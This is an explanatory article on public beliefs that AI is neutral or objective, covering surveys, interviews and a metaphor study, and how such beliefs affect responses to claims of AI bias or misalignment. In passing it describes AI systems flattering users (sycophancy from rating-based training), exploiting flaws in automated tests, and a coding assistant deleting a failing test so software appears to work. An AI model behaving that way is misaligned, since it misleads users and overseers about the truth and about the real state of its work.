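# Public beliefs that AI is objective, and how they affect debate about AI alignment

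## What people mean when they call AI objective

Many people think of artificial intelligence (AI) as objective, meaning neutral between sides, logical, and free of feelings and personal interest. This belief matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers often have to tell the public that a system is biased, deceptive or pursuing the wrong goal, and people who see the system as a neutral tool may interpret that claim differently from people who don't.

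In October 2025 the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, a research organisation, interviewed 53 people in India and the United States who used AI chatbots at least once a week. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that one American said chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so cannot give biased information. The Prindle Institute's 2024 essay *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?* contains a fuller version of this idea, in which a person who distrusts everyone else may turn to a chatbot because it has no beliefs, agendas or values of its own and bears nobody ill will. Shreya Dubey, a communication researcher in Amsterdam, gave a similar reason for running an experiment on people who believe conspiracy theories. Dubey told PsyPost that such people tend to see mainstream media as "agenda-driven" and may see a chatbot as more neutral (*News chatbots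 that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*).

### Five beliefs in one remark

When people say that AI "has no agenda", they may be expressing up to five separate beliefs: that AI is impartial (it favours no group or side), logical (its conclusions follow from its premises), without emotion (it feels nothing), without motives (it wants nothing) and accurate (its answers are right).

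Any of these can be true while the others are false. One of the 53 interviewees asked a chatbot about college football and got last year's schedule, which was wrong but favoured no team. A voter guide can be accurate in every sentence and still favour one candidate, because it lists that candidate's achievements and the other's scandals. A lender's formula that marks down every applicant from a poor district is consistent but unfair to the careful borrowers who live there. A nurse may sense correctly that a patient is getting worse before she can give any reason. A furious referee can call a match fairly. A butcher's scale that reads fifty grams heavy has no feelings or wishes, but it makes every customer overpay.

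People easily confuse emotion with motive because the two usually occur together in humans. A chess program has no feelings, but it selects every move to help it win, and an opponent who ignored that goal would lose. Whether the goal counts as a motive depends on whether a motive requires a mind, but this hardly matters for predicting the program's next move.

Users hold the five beliefs to different degrees. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study in which people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI, participants whose belief in the theory fell mostly credited the AI with new facts and clear, logical argument. Among those whose belief did not fall, some said the AI was biased towards an "official story" and some found it cold. One person can also hold some of the five beliefs and reject others. Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT,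 but called it "just kind of a people pleaser" in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). He relied on it for information about the candidates but did not consider it impartial towards his own opinions.

### Folk theories and how researchers study them

A folk theory is an informal explanation that people use to understand how something works. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, adds that such theories are often partial and unspoken. Lin also notes that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the person who holds it, and engineers have folk theories too. One Indian interviewee told Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues that a chatbot is "nothing but a library". Others reasoned that an answer must be neutral if it linked to several outlets with different political leanings, and only one of the 53 interviewees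 wondered aloud how much weight each outlet carried in the answer.

Researchers identify these theories mostly through interviews. Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues used a think-aloud method, in which interviewees shared their screens, put questions to a chatbot of their choice and explained what they were doing and why. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reports 20 interviews, each ending with questions about how reliable, technically competent and understandable the system was, and how much faith the person had in its answers. Such interviews can show which theories exist but not how common each one is, so Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues avoid giving frequencies.

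People's theories of how an AI system works can also be checked against the system itself. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) reports the views of people who had been interviewed by an AI system. One participant assumed that the bot followed a script and concluded that AI suits standardised settings where nobody may deviate, but the system had generated most of its turns. The paper calls such beliefs corrigible because better disclosure could correct them. It distinguishes them from objections to what it means to have a machine conduct an interview at all, which would remain even if people understood the software perfectly. The same distinction applies to beliefs that AI is objective. "It has no opinion, so it can't be biased" is partly a claim about how AI works, and new information can change that part.

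### Mechanical objectivity

Trust in machines draws on an older ideal, mechanical objectivity, which means removing human judgement from a procedure so that fixed rules determine the outcome, whoever applies them. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* (Schenk, 2025) gives scientific photography and modern accounting as examples. A machine is the natural symbol of this ideal because it has no inclinations of its own, whereas people need self-discipline to apply a rule against theirs.

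Sociologists have stressed the appeal of AI's lack of a mind. In an ethnographic study that Schenk cites, judges and police officers defended predictive algorithms as a way to reduce bias and make their decisions more reliable. Psychologists, by contrast, have stressed that people hesitate to accept AI in moral matters because it lacks empathy. Much of their work concerns mind perception, the attribution of capacities such as planning and feeling. Research on hiring, also cited by Schenk, traced people's aversion to algorithms to the belief that an algorithm cannot see what is unique about an applicant. People can therefore see AI's lack of a mind as both an advantage and a flaw, which partly explains how they can call AI neutral and still distrust it.

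Schenk tested the effects of consistency and empathy in a survey experiment with 793 students in Zurich and Lucerne. The students read about an AI that decides, without human involvement, whether to convict someone of an assault that caused minor injury. Schenk independently varied whether the AI always reached the same decision when the events were the same, and whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim. Most students judged all four combinations. Each feature made using the AI more acceptable, and neither cancelled the other's effect. On a five-point scale of permissibility, consistency added 0.26 points and empathy added 0.45. The effect of empathy was nearly twice as large among students who placed a high value on their ties to other people as among those who placed a low value on them. The participants were students judging an imaginary court, and an AI that truly empathises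 is also imaginary, so the exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to chatbots.

Schenk also distinguishes mechanical objectivity from freedom from bias and from reliability. A formula that predicts reoffending may always return the same output for the same input and still discriminate against Black defendants or predict badly. Chatbots are not even very consistent, because they usually draw each word from a range of probable ones, so the same question can get two different answers. People who assume that a machine performs better than a person (a shortcut communication researchers call the machine heuristic) may be trusting chatbots because calculators have been reliable.

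### How a language model is built, and where a slant gets in

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The model is trained to match the text, so it tends to over-represent whatever the text over-represents. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) describes the objective as matching the data rather than being truthful. It is a conceptual paper from an AI company and offers no new measurements, but its description fits the standard procedure. According to the Prindle Institute essay, a chatbot can be only as neutral as the content it draws on. Many of the Indian interviewees turned to chatbots to escape the bias of mainstream media, apparently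 without considering that the models had learned largely from that same media.

Developers then train the model further on example conversations and on ratings. Human raters, or another AI model, compare answers, and the training adjusts the weights to favor the kind of answer that scores well. This can give the model an aim that developers didn't intend. Raters tend to like answers that agree with them, so training can strengthen agreement even where the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Its strength depends on the training. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, measured half as much sycophancy in its model Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6 when people asked for guidance on relationships. Similarly, if a model can pass an automated test by exploiting a flaw in it, training strengthens the exploit along with the skill.

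The later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. For this reason, Lin counts the idea that it only adds a polite surface to a neutral model among the six misconceptions. The pretrained model was also not neutral to begin with.

Finally, developers build the model into a product, adding written instructions that the user normally does not see, filters, and often a search tool. Schneier on Security's *Can You Trust AI?* (2023) recalls how researchers uncovered the secret rules of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which were mostly harmless but which the company could change at any time. The same essay asks whether a chatbot that plans a holiday picked the hotel for the traveller's sake or because the hotel chain had paid. The search tool also lets outsiders influence the product's answers. The political scientist Yamil Velez expects chatbots to favour candidates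 who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), and campaign strategists have begun to publish material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points.

Users also add a slant through their requests. Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude gave no recommendation at first, because developers train these models to avoid political questions that could expose a bias. When she asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, it advised a vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. A person who sees only the first kind of response could easily conclude that chatbots "don't have an opinion", although the developer chose to make the product respond that way.

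### Bias, misalignment and deception

Bias is a systematic slant in a system's outputs, whether against a group or towards a political view. It requires no prejudiced intent, so the American interviewee's inference fails. Like the butcher's scale, a system can be slanted without having an opinion.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. A system pursues an outcome if its behaviour keeps tending towards that outcome as circumstances change, as a chess program's moves tend towards checkmate. Sycophancy is a mild case, in which developers wanted honest help but training on ratings taught the system to agree with users. Bias and misalignment can occur separately. A chatbot that follows its owner's instruction to favour one party is biased, but aligned from the owner's point of view. If a programming assistant deletes a failing test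 so that the software appears to work, it is misaligned without being biased against anyone.

Deception has two senses, and people often switch between them when arguing about AI. In the everyday sense, to deceive is to try to make someone believe what one knows to be false. A contributor to *AI is wonderful and will make your life better! (not)*, a thread on an internet message board, uses this sense to argue that a language model has no intent and therefore "can't lie". Bertina and Shakeri likewise call it meaningless to ascribe deceptive intent to a model, though they grant that the effects on users are real and sometimes harmful. In the functional sense, deception is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others to the system's advantage, with or without conscious intent. A moth with wings like bark deceives birds in this way. For a language model, the advantage might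 be a higher rating or a finished task. A chatbot that mistakenly gives a user last year's football schedule is not deceptive in this sense, because it gains nothing by the mistake. People dispute whether any current model has something that deserves to be called intent, but the functional sense can be applied without settling that question.

### From belief to reaction

The forum contributor believes that AI predicts words, infers that it has no intent, and so dismisses the claim that it lied as impossible. The American interviewee reasons the same way from "no opinion" to "no bias". Psychologists call the middle step motive attribution, a judgement about what an agent wanted when it acted. When people judge each other, it strongly affects blame.

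Other people start from different beliefs and reach different conclusions. One interviewee in the chatbot study called the systems a "black box" and worried that they might promote products without disclosing a financial interest. That person attributes the motive to the company and can easily believe an accusation of bias, even if the software itself has no motives. Reactions to a warning about misalignment are harder to predict. Someone who believes that AI has no motives may dismiss the idea of a system pursuing its own goals, while someone who thinks of AI as cold and logical may find it easy to believe. Both reactions are plausible inferences. Researchers have measured parts of the link between objectivity beliefs and reactions to warnings, mostly using claims about bias, but few studies have tested how the same people's belief that AI is objective affects their response to a report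 of misalignment.

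## What opinion surveys find about trust in AI's neutrality

Survey estimates of how many people believe that AI is neutral depend heavily on the question. Most Americans doubt that AI is unbiased, but answers can be much more favourable when the question is whether AI is less biased than people.

### Is AI unbiased?

YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens, between 31 March and 2 April, how much they trusted AI to do each of four things. About a third (32%) trusted it to make unbiased decisions (8% a great deal and 24% a fair amount), while 56% trusted it not much or not at all and 12% were unsure. Trust was lower for ethical decisions (23%) and 15 points higher for accurate information (47%) than for unbiased decisions.

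People can also doubt that AI is unbiased without being very worried about its bias. YouGov asked respondents how concerned they were about each of fifteen possible harms. The share who were very concerned was smallest for "the reinforcement of societal biases", at 37%, compared with 63% for deepfakes and 57% for a decline of human oversight in decision-making.

In June 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 US adults whether they would describe generative AI, such as ChatGPT, as a "neutral" tool. About 39% said no, 35% said yes and 26% were unsure (*Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral*, 2025). With a sample of this size, the gap between yes and no is too small to tell which view is more common.

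The answer options also make the result hard to interpret. The "yes" option combined the claim that generative AI is a neutral tool with the claim that "it all depends on how it is used". Someone who thinks that a chatbot leans left by default but will argue any side if asked might choose "yes" because of the second claim. The "no" option was that AI comes with assumptions however people use it. Neither option fits well for a respondent who thinks that the built-in assumptions and the user both matter, so the 35% is probably not an accurate count of people who believe that the software itself has no slant.

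In Britain, 38% of people trust AI not to discriminate, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026). That is close to the American figure for unbiased decisions, although the questions were worded differently.

Some absolute questions come closer to the belief that AI has no motives. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Only 20% agreed that generative AI can distinguish right from wrong, and 22% that it can make the right decisions without human supervision. But 42% agreed that these systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed. People who agree with that statement may find it hard to believe a report that a system pursued a goal nobody gave it, though the survey didn't test this. Respondents also didn't treat AI purely as a tool, since 65% agreed that generative AI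 should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions.

### Is AI less biased than people?

In December 2022, Pew Research Center asked 11,004 Americans how AI would compare with humans at several parts of hiring (*AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, 2023; sample size and date from Crouse, *66% of Americans would not want AI to help make hiring decisions*, 2023). Of those surveyed, 47% said AI would do better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, 15% said it would do worse, 14% expected no difference, and about a quarter were unsure.

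Yet 71% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, and only 7% favoured it. The other comparisons help to explain why. Of those surveyed, 44% thought AI would be worse than humans at seeing potential in applicants who don't quite fit the job description, and 17% thought it would be better. Similarly, 43% thought it would be worse at judging who would work well with colleagues. Opinion was about evenly divided on whether AI would be better at finding well-qualified applicants.

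In 2022, Pew Research Center also asked whether people would want to apply to an employer that used AI in hiring decisions, and let them give the main reason in their own words. Of the 66% who would not, 44% mentioned the lack of a human side. One man in his sixties wrote that patience, compassion and kindness "would be overlooked or undervalued". Only 3% of this group specifically mentioned design flaws that could lead to bias or discrimination. Of the 32% who would apply, 28% gave AI's objectivity, fairness or equal treatment as the reason. As shares of all adults, about 29% would not apply mainly because AI lacks the human factor, about 2% would not apply mainly because of its bias, and about 9% would apply mainly because of its fairness. Most opposition to AI in hiring therefore had little to do with a belief that AI was prejudiced.

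A Harris Poll survey from about the same time seems to contradict this. It was conducted for the American Staffing Association and found that 49% of employed job seekers believed AI recruiting tools were more biased than humans, according to HRTech Edge's *Distrust in Recruiting*. The sample was narrower, and job seekers may judge the tools by their own rejections. The wording also matters, because a program that marks down every gap in employment treats all applicants "in the same way" but disadvantages mothers who took time off. A respondent who had this in mind could tell Pew that AI is more consistent and still tell Harris that it is more biased.

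More recent surveys have asked whether AI does the whole job better than people. In spring 2026, YouGov found that 12% of Americans thought AI was better than professionals at choosing job candidates, while 50% thought it was worse. For judging court cases, the figures were 10% and 57%. Gallup (2026), in its annual survey with Bentley University, found little change in the view that AI is worse than people at making hiring recommendations, although Americans had become less positive about AI in general that year.

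The drop from Pew's 47% to YouGov's 12% is therefore not evidence that Americans stopped believing AI is even-handed. Choosing a candidate includes judging potential and character, and in 2022 people already expected AI to do this poorly. The newer questions don't measure views on equal treatment separately, so it is uncertain whether Americans still think AI would treat applicants more equally than a manager would.

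### How one person can give all three answers

Someone can consistently say that AI is biased, that it is less biased than a manager, and that it should not decide. For example, a job applicant might believe that a screening program wrongly rejects 5 in every 100 good candidates because of their background and that a typical manager wrongly rejects 15, but still think the program should not make the decision.

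Someone who thinks a hiring program is biased, but less so than a manager, will say no if a pollster asks whether she trusts AI to be unbiased, and yes if asked whether AI is less biased than a manager. She can still oppose letting the program make the final decision. Perhaps she thinks it would miss talent that a manager would notice, or that she couldn't argue with it. She might also worry that every employer in town will buy the same program, so that a candidate it rejects would be rejected everywhere, while someone rejected by one prejudiced manager could still try another firm.

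In Pew's survey, 47% of respondents thought AI would treat applicants more equally than humans would, and 71% opposed letting it make the final decision. These figures add up to 118%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 18% and at most 47% held both views.

In 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, found a gap between how many people think AI could decide better than politicians and how many want it to decide for them. In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them, and about half chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. So at least 89% of those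 who thought AI could decide better than their representatives did not choose to have it decide for their community.

In the same survey, 70.6% of participants said AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decided more accurately than humans. One widely accepted explanation was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. This is an objection to the machine's role, so evidence that the machine is fair or accurate does not answer it. The result is compatible with Schenk's finding that students thought a consistent AI judge more acceptable than an inconsistent one, since consistency can make an AI judge more acceptable without making it acceptable enough.

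Americans also distinguish between AI helping with a decision and AI making it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults by the National AI Opinion Monitor, a research project the university leads. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without human supervision who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. But 34% would let it assist with hiring, and 26% with parole. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involvement.

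These distinctions probably affect how people take a claim that an AI system is biased. The job applicant in the example already believes that the program is biased, so she would learn nothing new from a report that it is. To change her mind about whether it is better than a manager, the report would have to include evidence of how biased managers are. And if she opposes the program because she cannot argue with it, how biased either one is matters little. These are inferences from the logic of the questions, and polls alone cannot test them.

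### Trust in chatbots, companies and politicians

Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that 56.6% of participants in the project's surveys trusted AI chatbots and 15.5% distrusted them. Only 34.6% trusted the companies that make the chatbots, while 36.9% distrusted those companies. More participants trusted chatbots than trusted faith and community leaders (44.2%).

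The questions about chatbots and companies differed, however. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, participants said how far they trusted chatbots "to act in their best interests" and AI companies "to do what is right". The company question is broader, because a company may serve its customers well and still do wrong to workers or competitors. This difference in wording could account for part of the 21-point gap in distrust, although the gap is large and the project found that people distinguished between chatbots and the companies that make them in three rounds of about 1,000 people each.

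Neither question measures belief in neutrality. Trusting someone to act in one's best interests is close to the opposite of thinking them impartial. A defendant, for example, trusts her lawyer because he is on her side. A user may likewise trust a chatbot because it is patient and agrees with him. A person may also believe that a chatbot has no political slant and still not trust it, because it makes things up.

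Another figure from these surveys, 58%, has appeared with three different meanings. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, gives it as the share who agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. The same organization's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives it as the share who trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, which covers the fourth survey round, with about 1,050 participants, reports that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% said the same of elected officials. In that round, 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions than government representatives.

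The last version is the most likely to be right, because it matches the wording of the trust question and the project's other reports put agreement with the "better decisions" statement at 37% or 38%. A figure of 58% would mean that a majority thinks AI could govern better than politicians, but the surveys found that a minority does.

The claim about trusting chatbots "more" than officials is also inaccurate, because people rated the two separately. If 58% trust their chatbot and 28% trust officials, the share who trust the chatbot but not officials could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusts officials also trusts the chatbot, to 58%, if no one trusts both. A high rating relative to politicians may also reflect distrust of politicians more than trust in AI.

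Americans expressed much less trust when asked a similar question. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, only 29% agreed that generative AI systems are designed to operate in the public's best interest. The difference may not be only between countries, because the American question was about AI systems in general and the public's interest, while the global one was about chatbots and the participant's own interest. People may well trust a product that has helped them but doubt that the industry serves everyone.

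### Differences between groups

Younger people are more likely than older people to trust AI to be impartial. In the YouGov survey, 39% of people under 30 trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, compared with 22% of those aged 65 and over. Older people were also more often unsure. But Eom and colleagues found that younger people were also more likely to see AI as very or extremely risky for society (57% of 18-to-25-year-olds, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over).

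YouGov found that college graduates were more likely than people without a degree to trust AI to provide accurate information (57% versus 42%), but about equally likely to trust it to make unbiased decisions (33% versus 32%). One possible reason is that graduates have found chatbots useful for work but have also heard more about biased training data, though the survey does not show this.

Party differences depend on the question. Democrats (35%) and Republicans (37%) were about equally likely to trust AI to make unbiased decisions, and independents were somewhat less likely (28%). The Rutgers researchers asked about confidence in AI to act in the public interest and found that the gap between the parties reversed. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had such confidence. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while the overall figure stayed at 46%. People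 may answer a question about the public interest partly by thinking of who runs AI companies and who runs the government, and those associations can change even if people's views of what the software does stay the same.

Differences by race are harder to assess. In the YouGov survey, about 42% of Hispanic, 36% of Black and 31% of White respondents trusted AI to make unbiased decisions, but only about 155 respondents were Hispanic and 140 were Black, so the figures for those two groups each have a margin of error of around ten points. In 2022, Pew Research Center found that Black and Hispanic adults were less likely than White or Asian adults to think AI would treat job applicants more equally than humans would. Black adults were also the most likely to call racial bias in hiring a major problem, at 64%, so people who think human hiring is biased don't necessarily think AI would be fairer.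 Among Black adults who saw such bias as a problem, 47% expected more use of AI to reduce it, while 20%, about twice the share in other groups, expected AI to make it worse.

Frequent users of AI trust it more than people who never use it. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,090 US adults in November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Among those who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80% had some or a lot of trust in the information it provides, compared with 20% of those who never used it. The question concerned accuracy, so the result does not show whether heavy users think AI is more neutral. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to take it up, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects. Using AI also does not seem to teach people much about it. When the Rutgers researchers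 asked people whether twelve statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review that concentrates on North America and Europe, notes that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, participants in Asia reported more trust in AI companies and less in government, whereas Europeans leaned towards public institutions and regulation. Neither comparison isolates belief in neutrality, so it is unclear whether people in more optimistic countries also think AI is more impartial.

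### Sampling, wording and timing

YouGov surveys people who have volunteered for its panel and weights the sample to resemble the adult population. Its stated margin of error of 3.8 points covers chance variation, but not the possibility that people who join online panels see AI differently from people who don't. The Rutgers survey has the same weakness, which could matter more for AI than for most topics because people who rarely go online are less likely to appear in such samples and to use chatbots.

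The global figures warrant more caution. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited its 2026 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and 67% of them were under 35. The project describes the exercise as a structured dialogue, not a nationally representative poll. In American surveys, younger people and frequent users trust AI more, so the project's figures probably overstate global trust in chatbots.

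Small changes in a survey's wording can affect its results as much as the choice of sample. Asking whether AI is "unbiased", "neutral", "treats everyone the same" or "does not discriminate" may seem like asking the same question, but people judging a consistent rule with unfair effects would answer each version differently. Dreksler and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, and note a lack of high-quality studies that repeat the same questions over the years. This makes it hard to measure how opinion has changed since Pew's 2022 survey.

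Individual opinions also shift. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a panel recruited by random sampling, most of whom answered the same questions in early spring and again in summer 2026. It included no question about neutrality. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's expected effect on the United States was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to others. The average hardly moved, with 42% expecting a negative effect in the first survey and 39% in the second, so many people must have changed their answers in opposite directions. AI's neutrality is a more abstract topic, and fewer people have reason to think about it, so answers about it may be at least as changeable.

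## How people describe AI in interviews and metaphors

Survey respondents can only choose among the answers a pollster has written. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), for example, asked people how human-like their interactions with chatbots typically feel, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". Someone who thanks her chatbot but is sure it feels nothing could reasonably pick either end of that scale. In an interview, she could explain both the thanks and the belief, and she might mention an idea the survey didn't list, such as that a chatbot must be fair because it shows its sources.

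Interviews are a poor way to measure how common a belief is. Researchers usually choose interviewees for variety, not to represent a population, and the conversation partly follows what each person wants to talk about. Someone who never mentions bias may think AI is neutral, or the topic may just not have come up.

### Where lay theories come from

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups in which lay people tried to explain how chatbots such as ChatGPT work. Their theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it produces an answer, what characteristics it has, and what users can expect of it. Participants built these theories by interpreting technical terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. The theories influenced how they used chatbots.

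The 53 interviews by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) contain similar reasoning. In CNTI's *Case Studies*, an Indian user who catches ChatGPT in a mistake tells it to learn from the error. This fits the everyday meaning of "learning", but correcting a chatbot in conversation does not retrain the model. Some products do save notes about the user. An American trusted Google's AI Mode more than ChatGPT because AI Mode had not yet been caught "lying". The interviewee who called chatbots "nothing but a library" was comparing them to something familiar.

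A folk theory can also determine whom people blame. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined how users interpret "dark patterns" in chatbots, which are designs that manipulate users. Some participants attributed intentions to the system and thought its flattering or authoritative replies were its own attempts to persuade them. Depending on their theory, participants blamed the model, its designers or themselves.

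### How regular users explain bias and errors

CNTI interviewed 27 people in the United States and 26 in India for about an hour each. According to CNTI's *About This Study*, participants had to use chatbots weekly and follow the news at least somewhat closely. This excludes people who tried a chatbot and gave up on it, who may be the least willing to forgive its mistakes. The results generally include a theme if at least three interviewees in one country shared it, so readers cannot tell whether 3 or 20 of the 26 interviewees in India held a view.

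CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that some interviewees worried about bias in chatbots, while others saw chatbots as less biased than other sources. One American seemed to have some sympathy with both views. This person used Google's chatbot Gemini for local headlines and called it "pretty unbiased, unlike certain news channels", but also wished for an app "so unbiased that I knew I could trust it" and did not know of one. As with the survey questions about hiring, rating AI as less biased than an alternative did not mean that the person thought it was free of bias.

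Other interviewees tried to get neutral answers by choosing a particular product or telling the chatbot how to respond. One Indian interviewee used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web and lists its sources, to avoid "one-sided opinions" from officials and news channels. Another told ChatGPT to be "blunt" and "unbiased". Such an instruction may change the tone of an answer or add another point of view, but the user still has to judge whether the answer is balanced.

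Well over half of the interviewees remembered getting wrong information from a chatbot, though few could describe a particular case. These experiences did not discourage them. They could correct a chatbot and get a new answer, and CNTI found them more forgiving of chatbots than of news articles, which don't allow this.

The interviewees also explained chatbots' errors in ways that left much of their trust intact. Some blamed outdated sources. One American, who kept repeating "garbage in, garbage out", mostly blamed the wording of their own prompts and seemed less aware that the training data could be at fault. An Indian interviewee who worked in law began to check legal answers against books and Google searches after finding that a chatbot had invented facts about court cases, but still generally trusted chatbots to give a balanced view of the news by combining several sources. Someone who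 blames an error on an old web page or a vague question can accept that the answer was wrong and still believe that the chatbot is impartial.

The way people check AI answers may also protect their belief that AI is objective. Interviewees mostly checked an answer when the stakes were high or when it contradicted what they already thought. An answer slanted towards the user's own opinions would feel right, so the user would be unlikely to check it or notice the slant.

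The American who trusted AI Mode more said that ChatGPT had "lied to me over and over again with the best of intentions". They compared it to a neighbour who often lied, but still used ChatGPT more than Google's Gemini, largely out of habit.

In CNTI's *Chatbot Experience*, nearly all interviewees talked about chatbots in human terms, using words such as "friend", "mentor" and "coach". One Indian interviewee called a chatbot a "brother" or "guru" because it stayed patient with questions that would irritate friends and family. An American interviewee said "please" and "thank you" to a chatbot, but explained that "AI don't got feelings". These attitudes are compatible, since a chatbot may seem kind partly because it can't get angry.

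### What 11,790 metaphors show

CNTI interviewed only 53 people, so it could not establish whether such friendly descriptions are common or becoming more common. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 in each month of data collection. They asked participants to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." with the best metaphor for how AI works and to give a reason, and told them not to worry about accuracy. After removing 276 answers that closely resembled metaphors written by ChatGPT, they had 11,790 valid ones.

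To sort the metaphors, the researchers used a program that turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A second program grouped the metaphors into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. For example, they combined a cluster about chefs mixing ingredients with one about "stringing together ideas" and called the result "synthesizer". About 10% of the metaphors did not fit any of the 20 groups.

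| Change over the period | Metaphors and their share of all answers |
|---|---|
| More common | assistant 8%, robot 8%, child 4%, teacher 3%, friend 2%, god 1% |
| Less common | search engine 9%, computer 7%, library 5%, mirror 4%, synthesizer 3% |
| No clear change | tool 10%, brain 10%, force shaping the future 5%, genie 4%, lifeform 2%, animal 2%, unexplored realm 2%, folklore character 1%, thief 0.5% |

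The researchers then scored how human-like each metaphor made AI sound. They used AnthroScore, a method based on a language model that predicts missing words. For "AI is a teacher", it compares how probable the model finds "he" or "she" in place of "AI" with how probable it finds "it":

score = log((P(he) + P(she)) / P(it))

The score is above zero if a human pronoun is more probable, and the researchers counted every metaphor above zero as human-like.

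They measured warmth, meaning qualities such as friendliness, kindness and trustworthiness, using lists of words that earlier research had linked to warmth or coldness. They subtracted the average embedding of the cold words from that of the warm words to get a direction from cold to warm. A metaphor's warmth is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that direction, so it ranges from −1 to 1. They scored competence the same way.

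Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth rose by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. These are relative changes, so a rise from 20 human-like metaphors in every 100 to about 27 would be a 34% increase.

Of the 20 groups of metaphors, only "thief" was cold on average, which counts against the idea that the public simply sees AI as cold logic. But people who chose warm metaphors did not necessarily believe that AI has feelings. One participant compared AI to a genius friend who "doesn't have a high emotional capacity", another to a human brain that "operates without emotions", and a third to a deity that makes logical decisions but lacks empathy and morality. The study also did not measure whether people thought AI was impartial or had motives, so it cannot show whether those beliefs changed as the metaphors became warmer.

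The automatic scoring was sometimes wrong. It rated "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm, and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Any single score is therefore unreliable, but these mistakes matter less for a trend across thousands of metaphors, unless one kind of mistake became more common over time.

Cheng and colleagues describe the sample as nationally representative, but about two thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree and very few were over 65. The White share of participants also fell from 74% in May 2023 to 61% in April 2024, and non-White participants gave human-like metaphors more often. This shift can explain only a small part of the 34% increase in human-like metaphors. For it to explain the whole increase, non-White participants would have had to be about ten times as likely as White participants to give such a metaphor.

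The study also measured trust by asking participants whether AI would be accurate, safe and good for most people. Age, gender, race, date and use of AI tools together explained 12% of the differences in trust between participants, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. Warmth and competence predicted trust about equally well, and both were much better predictors than human-likeness. With the other factors held constant, people who compared AI to a mirror trusted it a little less than others, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it much less. Participants gave their metaphor before answering the trust questions, so choosing one may have influenced their answers.

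The share of people who choose a metaphor also differs from the share who hold the belief behind it. Only 5% of participants chose a library and 9% a search engine. But *How do people think AI works?* (2026), on Punya Mishra's blog, describes a survey in which 45% believed that AI responds to a prompt by looking up the exact answer in a database. People who call AI an assistant may well believe that it looks up its answers.

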